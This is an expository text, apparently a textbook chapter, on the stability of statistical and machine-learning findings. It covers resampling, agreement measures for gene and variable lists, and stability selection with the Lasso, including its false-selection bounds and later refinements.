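# Stability as a test of learned models and data findings

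## What it means for a result to be stable

In statistics and machine learning, a result is stable if it changes little when the data or the analysis changes in a way that could just as well have happened originally. The result may be a prediction, a list of important variables, a division of patients into groups or an explanation of what a model has learned. The change may be as small as leaving out a few patients or starting the same program from a different random number. Researchers check for stability because modern methods search through thousands of variables and nearly always return something. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) gives the example of K-means, a common clustering method that returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, whether or not the data contain any.

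In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose activity in breast tumours predicted whether the cancer would soon spread. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (2005), Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues applied the same method to the same data, changing only which patients they included. They drew 77 of the 96 patients at random, ranked 5,852 genes by how strongly each one correlated with survival, and kept the top 70, then repeated the process with another random draw of 77. Any two such groups have at least 58 patients in common, yet on average their lists shared only 33.7 of the 70 genes. When the researchers allowed the same patient to be drawn more than once, which makes the groups less alike, the average fell to 12.2.

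Well over a thousand genes correlated with survival, the top ones at between 0.3 and 0.5. With only 77 patients, each correlation carries noise of about 0.1, so small chance differences in which patients are sampled are enough to reshuffle the ranking. Using the same training patients throughout, Ein-Dor and colleagues also found seven other sets of 70 genes that predicted outcomes as well as the top 70 did, including one made up of the genes ranked 701 to 770.

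### Target, perturbations and measure

Was the 2002 finding stable, then? That depends on what one takes the finding to be. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, build this dependence into their definition, which has three parts. The *stability target*, T(D, λ), is the result under examination. It depends on the data D and on the algorithm λ, settings included, that produced it. The *perturbations* are a set 𝒟 of alternative datasets and a set Λ of alternative algorithms. Running the combinations gives a whole collection of results in place of one:

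{T(D, λ) : D ∈ 𝒟, λ ∈ Λ}

The *stability measure*, s(T; 𝒟, Λ), is a number describing how much the results in this collection agree. In the gene study, the target is the list of 70 genes, 𝒟 contains the random groups of 77 patients, Λ contains a single ranking method, and the measure is the average number of shared genes.

Whether a result is stable can depend on which output is compared. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast cancer datasets, with 1,372 patients in all, and compared both gene lists and predictions across random samples. With samples of 100 patients, lists of the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival shared on average 1.33% of their genes. Classifiers trained on samples of the same size, however, agreed on 83.3% of their predictions for patients held back from all of them. Both kinds of agreement rose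 with larger samples. With 300 patients the predictions agreed 94.61% of the time, while gene lists based on 600 patients still shared only 16.56% of their genes, even though two random draws of 600 from this pool have about 260 patients in common. A doctor who wants a prognosis could therefore correctly judge the results stable, while a biologist looking for a drug target could correctly judge them unstable.

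Calling a result stable has a definite meaning only relative to a particular aim and a particular perturbation, as Yu (2013) pointed out in *Stability*. For example, a gene list may change little when one patient is removed from the data but a lot when twenty are removed.

Yu and Kumbier count a change as a perturbation only if it is "appropriate", meaning that knowledge of the field and of how the data arose can justify it. A change to the data should imitate a process that could have produced the dataset but did not. The textbook example is drawing another random sample from the same population, which is almost the only case classical statistics deals with. Yu and Kumbier also include the choices people make before running any model, such as how a biologist puts measurements from several laboratories on a common scale, or which measurable quantity stands in for the question the biologist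 cares about. If another competent researcher might have chosen differently, that alternative counts as a perturbation.

### Resampling, the Lasso and random seeds

Collecting a second dataset is usually too expensive, so most checks reuse the data at hand. The oldest such check in machine learning is the training/test split. The analyst fits the model on one part of the data, the training set, and scores its predictions on the rest, the test set. Van 't Veer and colleagues trained on 78 patients and tested on 19. *Cross-validation* repeats the split several times. The analyst divides the data into blocks, often five or ten, fits the model on all blocks but one, measures the error on the block left out, and does the same for every other block. The analyst then uses the average error to compare different settings of the model. Yu and Kumbier regard cross-validation as better at choosing settings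 than at estimating the error, because errors from different blocks tend to rise and fall together, which makes their average vary a good deal.

Both procedures measure how well a model predicts. To see how much a result moves, analysts more often use subsampling or the bootstrap. *Subsampling* means rerunning the analysis on random parts of the data, drawn without replacement so that no patient appears twice. The *bootstrap* draws with replacement, usually as many cases as the original dataset holds, so some cases appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The bootstrap is often the harsher test because its samples have fewer patients in common. In the gene study, two subsamples of 77 from the 96 patients share at least 58, while two samples of 77 drawn with replacement share only about 30 different patients on average.

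Yu notes that statisticians readily accept subsampling and the bootstrap when the cases are independent draws from one source, or at least when their order carries no information. In daily temperatures or share prices, each value depends on the ones before it, so resampling single days destroys the pattern under study. The usual remedy is the *block bootstrap*, which draws stretches of consecutive observations and so preserves short-range dependence. Similarly, if a dataset holds ten scans from each of fifty patients, the analyst should draw patients and take all the scans of each, because a new study would include new patients, not just new scans of the same ones. Resampling single scans would leave nearly every patient in every sample and make the result look more stable than it is.

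The algorithm can change as well as the data. Many examples in this field involve the *Lasso*, a form of linear regression that selects variables as it fits. Ordinary regression looks for the coefficients β that make the squared prediction error as small as possible. The Lasso adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

β̂(λ) = the β that minimizes ‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here Y holds the outcomes, X the variables, and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and the Lasso selects the variables whose coefficients stay nonzero. A larger λ generally leaves fewer of them. We use the same letter as in T(D, λ) because changing the penalty is one way of changing the algorithm. Analysts usually set λ by cross-validation. A known weakness of the Lasso, as Allen and colleagues explain, is that it tends to pick one variable from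 a correlated group and drop the others, and which one it picks may differ from one subsample to the next.

Many algorithms also make random choices while they run. A neural network starts from random weights and reads its training examples in random order. The *random seed* is the number that fixes these choices, so the same seed on the same machine and software should give the same run. Training again with another seed is about the easiest perturbation to make, and it is a reasonable one because the original seed was arbitrary too.

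### Why stability is the least that reproducibility requires

The case for making stability a general requirement comes from Yu, who set it out in a lecture to the Bernoulli Society in 2012 and in the article that followed. Scientific findings increasingly come from running programs over large datasets in search of patterns. Before such a pattern counts as knowledge, it has to reappear in new data, preferably data that somebody else has collected. But the composition of any one dataset is partly accident. Yu's own example is brain imaging: a volunteer cannot lie in a scanner for very long, and whether the experimenter stops after two hours, or ten minutes earlier or later, is a judgement call. If a conclusion would have been different without those ten minutes, there is little reason to expect it to return in another laboratory, where the volunteers, the machine and the staff all differ.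 Stability under reasonable perturbations is therefore, in Yu's view, the minimum that reproducibility demands. (Yu uses "reproducibility" broadly here, to include agreement with new data.)

Ein-Dor and colleagues showed in 2005 that gene lists for breast cancer differ even when they come from a single dataset. This makes it unsurprising that published lists from different datasets hardly overlapped: a list of 456 genes from one group and a list of 231 from another had 17 in common. Researchers had puzzled over the small overlap and suspected differences in patients and laboratory equipment.

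Instability within one dataset is strong evidence that a finding will not hold up elsewhere, but stability is much weaker evidence that it will, because a new study differs from the original in more ways than a subsample can. Allen and colleagues describe stability as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable discovery.

The requirement can also reject real but faint effects, which may disappear from many of the reruns because each subsample is smaller than the full dataset. Yu accepts and even welcomes this, arguing that science currently suffers from too many claims. That is a judgement about which mistakes are worse. A team screening genes for cheap follow-up experiments may prefer to chase some false leads rather than miss a true one, and a strict stability requirement would not suit that team.

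Yu further holds that interpretation needs stability more than prediction does. Yu's group worked with a neuroscience laboratory that models how the visual part of the brain responds to films. For each small cube of brain tissue, the researchers used the Lasso to predict activity from thousands of features of the image, and cross-validation to set the penalty. The predictions were good. The scientific aim, though, was to learn which features drive each piece of tissue, and for that purpose Yu judged the models too unstable to interpret. (A different way of setting the penalty, which a later section describes, gave much smaller models that predicted almost as well.)

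This happens because cross-validation judges models by their prediction error. If two image features nearly always occur together, a model that uses one predicts just as well as a model that uses the other, so a handful of observations can determine which is selected. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions, but someone who interprets the selected feature as a fact about the brain may report a different one after the next scan.

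Stability matters for prediction too. *Stabilized Nearest Neighbor Classifier and Its Statistical Properties* (Sun, Qiao and Cheng, 2014) gives the example of film recommendations, where viewers notice at once if two consecutive suggestions come from entirely different genres, and lose trust in the service. A patient whose prognosis reverses when the hospital retrains its model has a better reason to complain, even if the model's average accuracy is unchanged.

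### Reproducibility, replicability, robustness and accuracy

Several terms overlap in meaning with stability, and authors use them differently. The most widely accepted definitions of *reproducibility* and *replicability* come from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), a survey, reports that the Academies define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. The following chapters use these definitions.

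Stability lies between reproducibility and replication. Checking reproducibility means repeating an analysis with nothing changed to see whether the same numbers come out, while replication uses entirely new data. A stability check deliberately changes something within one study to measure how much the result depends on it. The breast cancer gene list would be just as unstable even if it were perfectly reproducible, so that anyone who ran the original code on the data from the 78 original patients got the same 70 genes.

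The literature also uses "reproducibility" and "replicability" in other senses. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared definitions of the two terms from six contexts and found them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computer science, swapped its definitions after a standards organization asked it to match the usage in other sciences, so older computing papers may use "replicability" for what newer ones call "reproducibility". The same change affected theoretical work, where the property of an algorithm that produces identical output on two different samples was first called "reproducibility". *Stability is Stable* (2023) calls it "replicability" because the second sample is new data. Statisticians, including Sun and colleagues and Yu, often use "reproducibility" to mean agreement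 between independent datasets.

*Robustness* is harder to define. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) lists it among the terms that different authors use for different concepts. In classical statistics, a robust method keeps working when the data do not quite follow the distribution it assumes, for instance when extreme values are more common than expected. Yu and Kumbier keep "robustness" for this fairly narrow meaning and use "stability" for the much wider range of changes that an analysis can undergo, though they grant that at a high level stability is about robustness. The scope of "stability" also varies. Allen and colleagues use "stability analysis" only for a test against changes in the data, and they count the omission of model choice as a limitation, whereas Yu and Kumbier's definition includes the choice of model among the perturbations.

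Stability differs from *accuracy* because it compares results with each other rather than with the truth. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, labels a new object by majority vote among the k most similar objects in the training data. Sun and colleagues proved that, for large samples, the instability of this classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so increasing k makes it more stable. In their example, however, the error first falls as k grows and then rises again. When k includes every training object, the classifier gives every case the majority label, which makes it the most stable classifier in this family but also the least informative. In Kim's cancer data, with 500 training patients, the classifiers agreed with one another on more than 96% of predictions, yet the lowest average error rate that Kim obtained was 34.66%.

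### Measuring agreement

How to measure agreement depends on the type of target. For a single quantity, such as an estimated effect, analysts can report the spread of its values across perturbations, and Yu and Kumbier suggest using the 10th and 90th percentiles. For a class label, they can count how often two runs disagree. Sun and colleagues define the instability of a classification method as the probability that two classifiers, trained on two independent samples, give different labels to the same new object. For rankings, analysts use a *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two runs put the items in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

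The names of clusters are arbitrary, so group 1 in one run may be group 3 in the next. The Rand index therefore compares two runs by the share of pairs of objects that both runs put together or both keep apart. The *adjusted Rand index* rescales this share so that identical clusterings score 1 and random ones score 0 on average.

For lists of selected variables, the simplest score is the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of variables on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 10 variables that share 5 contain 15 different variables in total, so their Jaccard overlap is 5/15, or 1/3. Whether that is high depends on how many candidates the variables were selected from. Sharing 5 would be remarkable with 1,000 candidates, but with 20, two lists chosen at random would share 5 on average.

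In 2007 Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction for this. When two lists of k variables come at random from n candidates, the expected number in common is k²/n. The corrected score for two lists that share r variables is the overlap beyond chance, divided by the largest possible overlap beyond chance:

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

With 1,000 candidates the chance overlap is 100/1,000 = 0.1, and the score is (5 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1), or about 0.49. With 20 candidates the chance overlap is 100/20 = 5, and the score is 0. The same formula applies to the breast cancer lists, with k = 70 and n = 5,852.

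| Lists compared | Candidates | Shared | Jaccard at that overlap | Expected by chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists of 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Two lists of 10 | 20 | 5 | 0.33 | 5 | 0 |
| 70 genes, patients drawn without repeats | 5,852 | 33.7 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 70 genes, patients drawn with repeats | 5,852 | 12.2 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Without the correction for chance, longer lists look more stable just because they are longer. Kuncheva generated random sequences of variables, which have no stability by construction, and found that the Jaccard overlap rose as the lists grew while the corrected score stayed near zero. Chance also inflates agreement between predictions. Kim's classifiers agree on 83.3% of patients, but two people tossing coins would agree on about half.

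Kuncheva's formula works only if all the lists have the same length, which rules out the Lasso, whose lists vary from run to run. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, counted at least 15 measures in the literature and tested them against five requirements. A measure should cope with lists of different lengths. It should fall whenever the selection of variables becomes more variable, stay within fixed bounds, reach its maximum when all the lists are identical and only then, and have a constant expected value (they chose 0) for random selection. None of the 15 met all five, so the authors constructed one that does:

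Φ̂ = 1 − (average of s_f² over all d variables) / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)]

Here d is the number of candidates, k̄ is the average length of the lists, and s_f² measures how much the selection of variable f varies between runs. It is 0 for a variable that is always or never selected, and largest for one that appears on half of the lists. The denominator is the average s_f² expected from random selection. For lists of equal length, the formula gives exactly Kuncheva's score. In the example with 1,000 candidates, 10 variables appear on only one of the two lists, each with s_f² = 0.5. The average over all candidates is 0.005, the denominator is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the result is again about 0.49.

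The new measure also comes with confidence intervals, which matter because a stability score from a handful of reruns is only an estimate. Nogueira and colleagues interpret the scores using a scale from studies of how well medical raters agree: below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.75 is intermediate to good, and above 0.75 is excellent. These cut-offs are a convention rather than a mathematical result. On this scale, the breast cancer lists in the table fall in the intermediate band if patients are drawn without repeats and in the poor band if they are drawn with repeats, even though the data, method and measure are the same.

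Two lists of genes may disagree less than they appear to. If one list contains a gene and the other contains a near-copy, whose activity rises and falls with the first, the usual scores count a mismatch, although the lists carry almost the same information. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares scores that give credit for near-copies. Across all 16,384 possible pairs of variable sets from seven candidates, every adjusted score differed strongly from the unadjusted one. The only score without a correction for chance also differed strongly from all the others. A near-copy should count as a match for someone building a predictor, but perhaps not for someone who wants to know which of the two genes to block with a drug.

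### Who decides which perturbations are reasonable

One objection to testing stability is that the analyst can determine the verdict by choosing the perturbations. Somebody who wants a stable result can leave out one patient at a time instead of twenty, or try two nearly identical models and report that they agree. The analyst also chooses how to measure stability. Nogueira and colleagues cite a warning that, with so many measures available, researchers may come to favor the one that makes their method look best, perhaps without meaning to.

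Yu and Kumbier concede the premise. The choice of perturbations is, they write, a subjective human judgement. Their reply is that conventional statistics is in the same position and hides it better. A textbook confidence interval also depends on an imagined set of alternative datasets, namely those that an assumed probability model would generate. If the researcher drew the sample at random, the model describes something that physically happened. If not, it exists only in the analyst's mind, and the interval has little objective meaning until someone justifies the model. So they ask for the same thing in every case: the analyst must write down which perturbations the study used and argue for them from knowledge of the field, in the publication and in the accompanying code and notes, so that others can dispute the choice. (The full workflow that they build on this idea comes later.)

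This answers the charge of special pleading, because it holds stability to the standard that any statement of uncertainty ought to meet, but it does not supply a rule for choosing perturbations. Two careful teams could document different sets of perturbations and reach different verdicts on the same dataset, as in the last two rows of the table. Documentation lets a reader see where the teams differ and ask which set better resembles a new study. For the gene lists, the draws with repeats come closer, because a new study would recruit new patients and these draws have fewer patients in common. Ein-Dor and colleagues used them for that reason. Agreement is harder to reach on choices about cleaning the data or framing the question, because there is no standard population of reasonable analysts to sample from.

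Documentation also cannot show what the analyst leaves out of it. A researcher who finds one target unstable may try others until one appears stable, and that target will look more stable than it is. Yu and Kumbier suggest holding back test data from the start, so that the analyst searches for stable targets only in the training data and then evaluates them on the test data.

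## Selecting variables that survive resampling

Choosing the Lasso's penalty λ by cross-validation aims for the best predictions, but the resulting penalty is usually too light to identify which variables matter. The Lasso shrinks all coefficients, including those of the variables that really drive the outcome, and shrinking these too far makes the predictions worse. A lighter penalty avoids this but keeps many irrelevant variables with tiny coefficients. These variables do little harm to the predictions, but which ones are selected depends on chance correlations in the sample, which change whenever a few patients are replaced. The chosen λ also changes with the sample, because the cross-validated error is often nearly flat around its minimum.

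Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, showed that the Lasso can select irrelevant genes, using data on a bacterium that makes vitamin B2. They had 115 samples with the activity of 4,088 genes, and wanted to know which genes affect how much vitamin the bacterium produces. They left six promising genes unchanged and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples, which destroys any link between these genes and vitamin production. Any shuffled gene the Lasso then selects is a mistake, and with the cross-validated penalty it selected 14. A better penalty would not have solved the problem, because whenever the penalty was light enough for the Lasso to select all six unshuffled genes, it also selected many shuffled ones.

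### Counting how often each variable appears

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy, *stability selection*, does not replace the Lasso but runs it many times. It works with any selection method that has a setting for how much to select (the *base method*), and it has four steps:

1. Draw a random half of the observations, without replacement.
2. Run the base method on this half over a range of penalties, and note which variables it selects at each one.
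3. Repeat this for about 100 random halves. For each variable k and penalty λ, compute the *selection frequency* Π̂ₖ(λ), which is the share of halves on which the base method selected k.
4. Keep every variable whose highest frequency over the range of penalties reaches a threshold τ, usually between 0.6 and 0.9:

{k : max over λ of Π̂ₖ(λ) ≥ τ}

The idea is close to bagging, except that it counts how often the runs select each variable instead of averaging their predictions. In the vitamin data, four of the six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled gene.

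The procedure takes a manageable amount of computation. When there are more variables than observations, the Lasso's running time grows with the square of the sample size, so a run on half the data takes a quarter of the time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that 100 such runs take about three times as long as ten-fold cross-validation.

The researchers also applied stability selection to gene networks, where the variables are the possible links between pairs of genes. With 160 genes, there are 12,720 possible links. After the researchers shuffled each gene's values separately, so that no real links remained, the usual Lasso-based method still drew many links, while stability selection drew very few or none.

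A selection frequency of 0.8 means that the base method selected the variable in 80% of the random half-samples, not that the variable has an 80% chance of being relevant. It also isn't a good estimate of the probability that the method would select the variable using all the data. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, point out that the frequency is an unbiased estimate of the selection probability at half the sample size, but is generally biased for the full sample. They accept this bias in return for a less noisy estimate. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) reports a simulation in which resampled frequencies differed systematically from the Lasso's actual selection probabilities, with both bootstrap samples and subsamples.

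### How many false selections to expect

The main attraction of stability selection is a limit on its mistakes. Let p be the number of candidate variables, and q the average number that the base method selects on a half-sample, counting every variable that it selects at any penalty in the range. Let V be the number of irrelevant variables ("noise variables") that end up on the final list. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that for τ above 1/2 the expected value of V satisfies

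E(V) ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1)p)

With p = 1,000 candidates and q = 50, q²/p is 2.5. At τ = 0.6 the bound is 2.5/0.2 = 12.5 false selections, and at τ = 0.9 it is 2.5/0.8, or about 3.1. In practice, analysts decide how many false selections they can tolerate, fix τ, and solve for q. They then start with a very heavy penalty and lower it until about q variables have entered the model.

The proof assumes that the base method does no worse than random guessing, meaning that relevant variables make up at least as large a share of its selections as of all candidates. It also assumes that the noise variables are *exchangeable*. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, explain that in practice this means all noise variables have the same selection probability, as they would if, for example, they all had the same correlation with the relevant variables.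 Random guessing would select each candidate with probability q/p, so under these assumptions the base method selects any given noise variable on a half-sample with probability at most q/p, which is 0.05 in the example.

Splitting the data at random gives two halves with no observations in common, so the chance that the base method selects a given noise variable on both is at most 0.05², or 0.0025. If the variable's selection frequency over all possible splits reaches 0.6, the method misses it on the first half in at most 40% of splits, and likewise on the second. It therefore misses the variable on at least one half in at most 80% of splits and selects it on both in at least 20%. (For a general threshold τ, this last share is at least 2τ − 1, which is why τ has to exceed 1/2.) Across datasets, however, the share of splits in which the method selects the variable on both halves averages at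 most 0.0025. *Markov's inequality* states that a quantity that is never negative and has average m reaches a level a with probability at most m/a. The share therefore reaches 0.2 with probability at most 0.0025/0.2 = 0.0125, and with up to 1,000 noise variables the expected number of false selections is at most 12.5.

Each subsample contains half the data, the largest size that allows a second subsample of the same size with no overlap. Subsamples of 80% would need a different bound.

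Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than they would like, and real genes almost certainly violate it. They therefore tested the bound on two real sets of predictors, the 4,088 genes and 660 DNA patterns, and simulated the outcomes so that they knew which variables were relevant. They aimed for at most 2.5 false selections, and the procedure kept to this limit very well. It selected nearly as many relevant variables as the cross-validated Lasso, with far fewer false ones.

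### Complementary pairs

The original bound assumes frequencies computed from every possible half-sample. Nobody does this in practice, since even a dataset of 15 observations has 6,435 half-samples. Shah and Samworth instead draw random halves and run the base method on both each half and its complement. With these *complementary pairs*, the argument from the two halves works for any number of pairs, even one.

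Shah and Samworth also managed without exchangeability and without the assumption about random guessing. But then nothing connects a variable's being irrelevant with how often the base method selects it, so the guarantee can no longer be about false variables. It is about variables with a low selection probability, at most some value θ:

expected number of them on the final list ≤ θ/(2τ − 1) × expected number of them that one run on half the data selects

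With θ = q/p = 0.05 and τ = 0.6, the factor is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. So stability selection keeps, on average, at most a quarter of the variables with below-average selection probability that a single run selects. If the two older assumptions hold, all noise variables belong to this below-average group, and the original bound follows.

Shah and Samworth think this is all one can hope for, since stability selection depends entirely on its base method. If the Lasso selects an irrelevant variable on 90% of half-samples, resampling won't screen it out. Hofner and colleagues think this hardly matters in practice, because a variable selected so often is hard to regard as noise. That is reasonable for prediction but not for finding a drug target, because a gene that is merely correlated with the important ones is the wrong target no matter how often the Lasso selects it.

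A matching guarantee limits how many variables with a high selection probability the procedure misses. It holds only for thresholds below 1/2, so no single threshold provides both guarantees.

Shah and Samworth also tightened the bound. Markov's inequality allows an extreme case in which the share of splits where both halves select a variable is always either zero or exactly 2τ − 1, but in their simulations the distribution of this share tailed off smoothly. If the distribution has a single peak, which Hofner and colleagues say generally seems true in practice, the bound falls by half or more. A stricter condition on the shape, called *r-concavity*, tightens it further, but that bound has no simple formula and requires a separate algorithm. The table shows the bounds for 1,000 candidates, using 50 complementary pairs for the single-peak version.

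| Threshold τ | Original bound, q = 50 | Single-peak bound, q = 50 | Largest q that keeps the original bound at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 28 |

### Too few discoveries

As the last column shows, an analyst who will tolerate only one false selection among 1,000 candidates must stop lowering the penalty once 14 to 28 variables have entered on a typical half-sample. At such heavy penalties, many relevant variables cannot yet be distinguished from noise.

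Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated Path Stability Selection*, measured how many relevant variables stability selection misses. They simulated 100 datasets, each with 200 observations and 1,000 independent variables, of which 20 were relevant. The cross-validated Lasso selected about 14 of the 20, along with more than 50 irrelevant variables. The original version of stability selection and both of Shah and Samworth's tighter versions found relatively few of the relevant variables and usually selected no irrelevant ones, even when the target allowed several. Some of the 20 had coefficients close to zero, so no method could have found them all, but stability selection also missed many that the Lasso found. Meinshausen and Bühlmann saw a much smaller loss in their own tests, which involved at most 12 relevant variables.

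Meinshausen and Bühlmann write that results vary surprisingly little for thresholds τ between 0.6 and 0.9, but Melikechi and Miller cite several later studies in which results varied a good deal. This may be partly because, for a fixed target, changing τ also changes q and with it the range of penalties, as the table shows.

Melikechi and Miller's remedy, *integrated path stability selection*, uses the same half-samples but scores the variables differently. The original method looks only at a variable's highest frequency. The new one takes an average over the whole range of penalties, so that it makes a difference whether a variable was selected often over a wide stretch or only at the very end. Before averaging, it transforms each frequency x into

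(2x − 1)² if x is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise

A frequency of 0.6 becomes 0.04 and a frequency of 0.9 becomes 0.64. A second version uses the cube in place of the square. The expression 2x − 1 is the one from the proof, the smallest share of splits in which both halves must have selected the variable. For a noise variable this share is usually tiny, and squaring it makes it far smaller still, so Markov's inequality gives a much lower limit. For the squared version with B complementary pairs and a threshold t on the score, the bound is

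E(V) ≤ (1/t) × average over λ of [ q(λ)²/(Bp) + (B − 1)q(λ)⁴/(Bp³) ]

where q(λ) is the expected number of variables selected at penalty λ alone. To compare this with the original bound, take a single penalty with q = 50, p = 1,000 and B = 50. The bracket is then about 0.056. Requiring a frequency of 0.6 means setting t = 0.04, which gives a bound of 1.4 in place of 12.5. Requiring 0.9 means setting t = 0.64, which gives 0.09 in place of 3.1. The analyst can therefore move on to lighter penalties, where more of the relevant variables appear, without exceeding the target.

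The tighter bound relies on a stronger assumption, that the chance of the base method selecting a noise variable on both halves of two separate splits is at most (q/p)⁴. This would hold if the four halves were independent samples, but both splits divide the same data, so a noise variable that looks good by chance in one split will tend to look good in the other. Melikechi and Miller study this assumption empirically.

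In 24 sets of simulations with different kinds of outcomes and correlations, the new method nearly always came closer to the target number of false selections than the older versions did. It also found more of the relevant variables, often substantially more. The table gives the results for one simulated dataset with 15 relevant variables out of 200 and for two real datasets, one of 125 proteins measured in 351 prostate cancer patients and the other of 1,908 genes measured in 62 samples of cancerous and normal colon tissue. The target was one false selection, except in the colon data, where it was one half.

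| Method | Simulated: relevant found | Simulated: false | Prostate: proteins | Colon: genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stability selection | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Single-peak bound | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| r-concave bound | 3 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Integrated, squared | 6 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Integrated, cubed | 8 | 1 | 10 | 16 |

Nobody knows which proteins and genes are the right ones in the real data. Melikechi and Miller searched the medical literature and found support for all the additional proteins and genes. This is fairly weak evidence because researchers have linked a great many genes to cancer, so the simulations are more convincing. A search on randomly chosen genes would have been a useful comparison.

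### Near-duplicates split the vote

Stability selection can also miss a strong signal if several variables carry it. Suppose ten genes all reflect the activity of one biological process that nobody measured directly. The Lasso tends to pick just one gene from such a group, and not always the same one. Each gene therefore has a selection frequency of about 1/10, far below any threshold, even though one of the ten is selected in nearly every resample.

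*Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves a simple case of this. The outcome depends on a hidden variable Z and, less strongly, on a variable the analyst observes directly. The analyst also has two near-copies of Z, each equal to Z plus a little noise. In large samples, as the penalty falls, the Lasso typically selects one of the near-copies first, with either equally likely, then the weaker variable, and only later the other near-copy. Across half-samples, the Lasso therefore tends to select each near-copy about half the time, while it can select the weaker variable nearly every time.

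They also simulated 200 observations of 100 variables: ten near-copies of a hidden variable (each correlated at 0.9 with it), ten weaker relevant variables and 80 noise variables. Any one of the near-copies would have been more useful for prediction than any of the other 90 variables, yet the near-copies were selected less often than many of the weaker relevant variables. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted worse than the plain Lasso.

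Faletto and Bien's *cluster stability selection* addresses this problem by recording how often the Lasso selects at least one member of a cluster of similar variables. In the example with ten genes, that frequency would be close to 1. If a cluster is selected often enough, the method replaces its members with a weighted average, with weights that can depend on how often the Lasso selected each one. Averaging cancels some of the noise in the individual measurements, so the average can predict better than the best single member. Faletto and Bien show that the earlier error guarantees also hold for clusters.

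Some earlier repairs count votes for groups but then keep every member, and others merge similar variables before running the Lasso. Textbooks often advise dropping all but one of a set of highly correlated variables. All of these require the analyst to know the clusters or estimate them from the data, and the estimated clusters may be unstable. Selecting clusters also gives a different kind of answer, because a biologist learns that something in a group of genes matters but not which gene.

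### Irrelevant variables that pass every time

Correlation can also cause an irrelevant variable to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example with 200 observations and 200 variables. Variables 1 and 2 are relevant, each with a coefficient of 1, and are uncorrelated with each other. Variable 3 is irrelevant but has a correlation of ρ with both. If ρ is greater than 0.5, the Lasso always selects variable 3 along with the other two.

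Shrinkage causes this. A variable enters the Lasso when its covariance with the unexplained part of the outcome reaches λ. Because the Lasso shrinks the coefficients of variables 1 and 2, it leaves part of each variable's contribution to the outcome unexplained, in proportion to λ. Variable 3 correlates with both unexplained parts, and its covariance with them adds up to 2ρλ, which exceeds λ when ρ is above 0.5. Neither more data nor resampling would help, since every half-sample has the same correlations. The *irrepresentable condition* requires these sums to stay below λ for all irrelevant variables. We call an irrelevant variable that violates it a decoy.

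Meinshausen and Bühlmann's solution is the *randomized Lasso*. In each run, every variable gets its own penalty, drawn at random between λ and λ/α, where α is a number such as 0.5. A decoy with a heavy penalty has a higher threshold for entry and is often left out, whereas strong relevant variables are still selected. A single run is not very useful, but over many runs the decoy is selected less often. In the example, the selection probabilities of variables 1 and 2 stayed close to 1, while that of variable 3 became much lower. In the vitamin data, the randomized Lasso ranked all six unshuffled genes above the shuffled ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved that, as the sample grows, the method finds exactly the relevant variables even where the irrepresentable condition fails, provided that their coefficients are large enough and that correlations among small sets of variables are not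 too extreme.

In *2D Stability Selection*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) add random noise to every entry of the data before each run, repeat this at several noise levels, and average the selection frequencies over the levels. They call this *design jittering*. In one simulation with 1,000 variables and ten decoys, the Lasso under ordinary stability selection chose the decoys on 47% of half-samples, almost as often as the four weaker relevant variables (56%). When noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 was added, it chose the decoys on only 9%. With a standard deviation of 3, it almost never chose the weaker relevant variables either.

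Jittering works because the noise has a predictable average effect. If the noise has variance δ², then averaging the squared prediction error over it gives the original error plus a term proportional to δ²‖β‖², where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. This is the penalty used in *ridge regression*, and combining it with the Lasso's own penalty gives a known method, the *elastic net*. When the relevant variables are uncorrelated with one another, the quantity that has to stay between −1 and 1 for a decoy to be kept out becomes

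A/(1 + δ²) + (δ²/(1 + δ²)) × B/λ

A is the sum of the decoy's correlations with the relevant variables, each multiplied by the sign of that variable's coefficient, and B is the decoy's covariance with the outcome. As the noise grows, the formula puts less weight on A and more on B/λ. Jittering therefore helps against decoys that have little correlation with the outcome. The decoys in Nouraie and colleagues' main comparison are of this kind, with A = 1.125 and B = −0.1. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's example, A and B both equal 2ρ, and B/λ is greater than 1 at any penalty small enough to select a variable. The formula then averages two numbers above 1, so no amount of noise would remove variable 3, although the randomized Lasso does suppress it.

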